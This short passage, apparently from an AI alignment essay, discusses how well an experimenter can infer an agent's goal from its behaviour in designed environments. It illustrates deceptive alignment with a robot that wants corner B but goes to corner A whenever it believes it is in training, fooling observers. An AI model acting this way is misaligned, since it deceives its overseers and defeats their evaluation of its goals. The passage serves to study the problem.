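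In principle, an experimenter who can design new environments and watch what the agent does in each can identify its goal exactly. This assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, always pursues its goal as well as possible, and generalizes perfectly to new environments, which language models are unlikely to do. Deceptive alignment adds a difficulty that no choice of environments removes. The robot that wants to reach corner B will go to corner A in every test that it believes is part of training, and an observer who scored those runs would conclude that it is highly goal-directed and has exactly the right goal.
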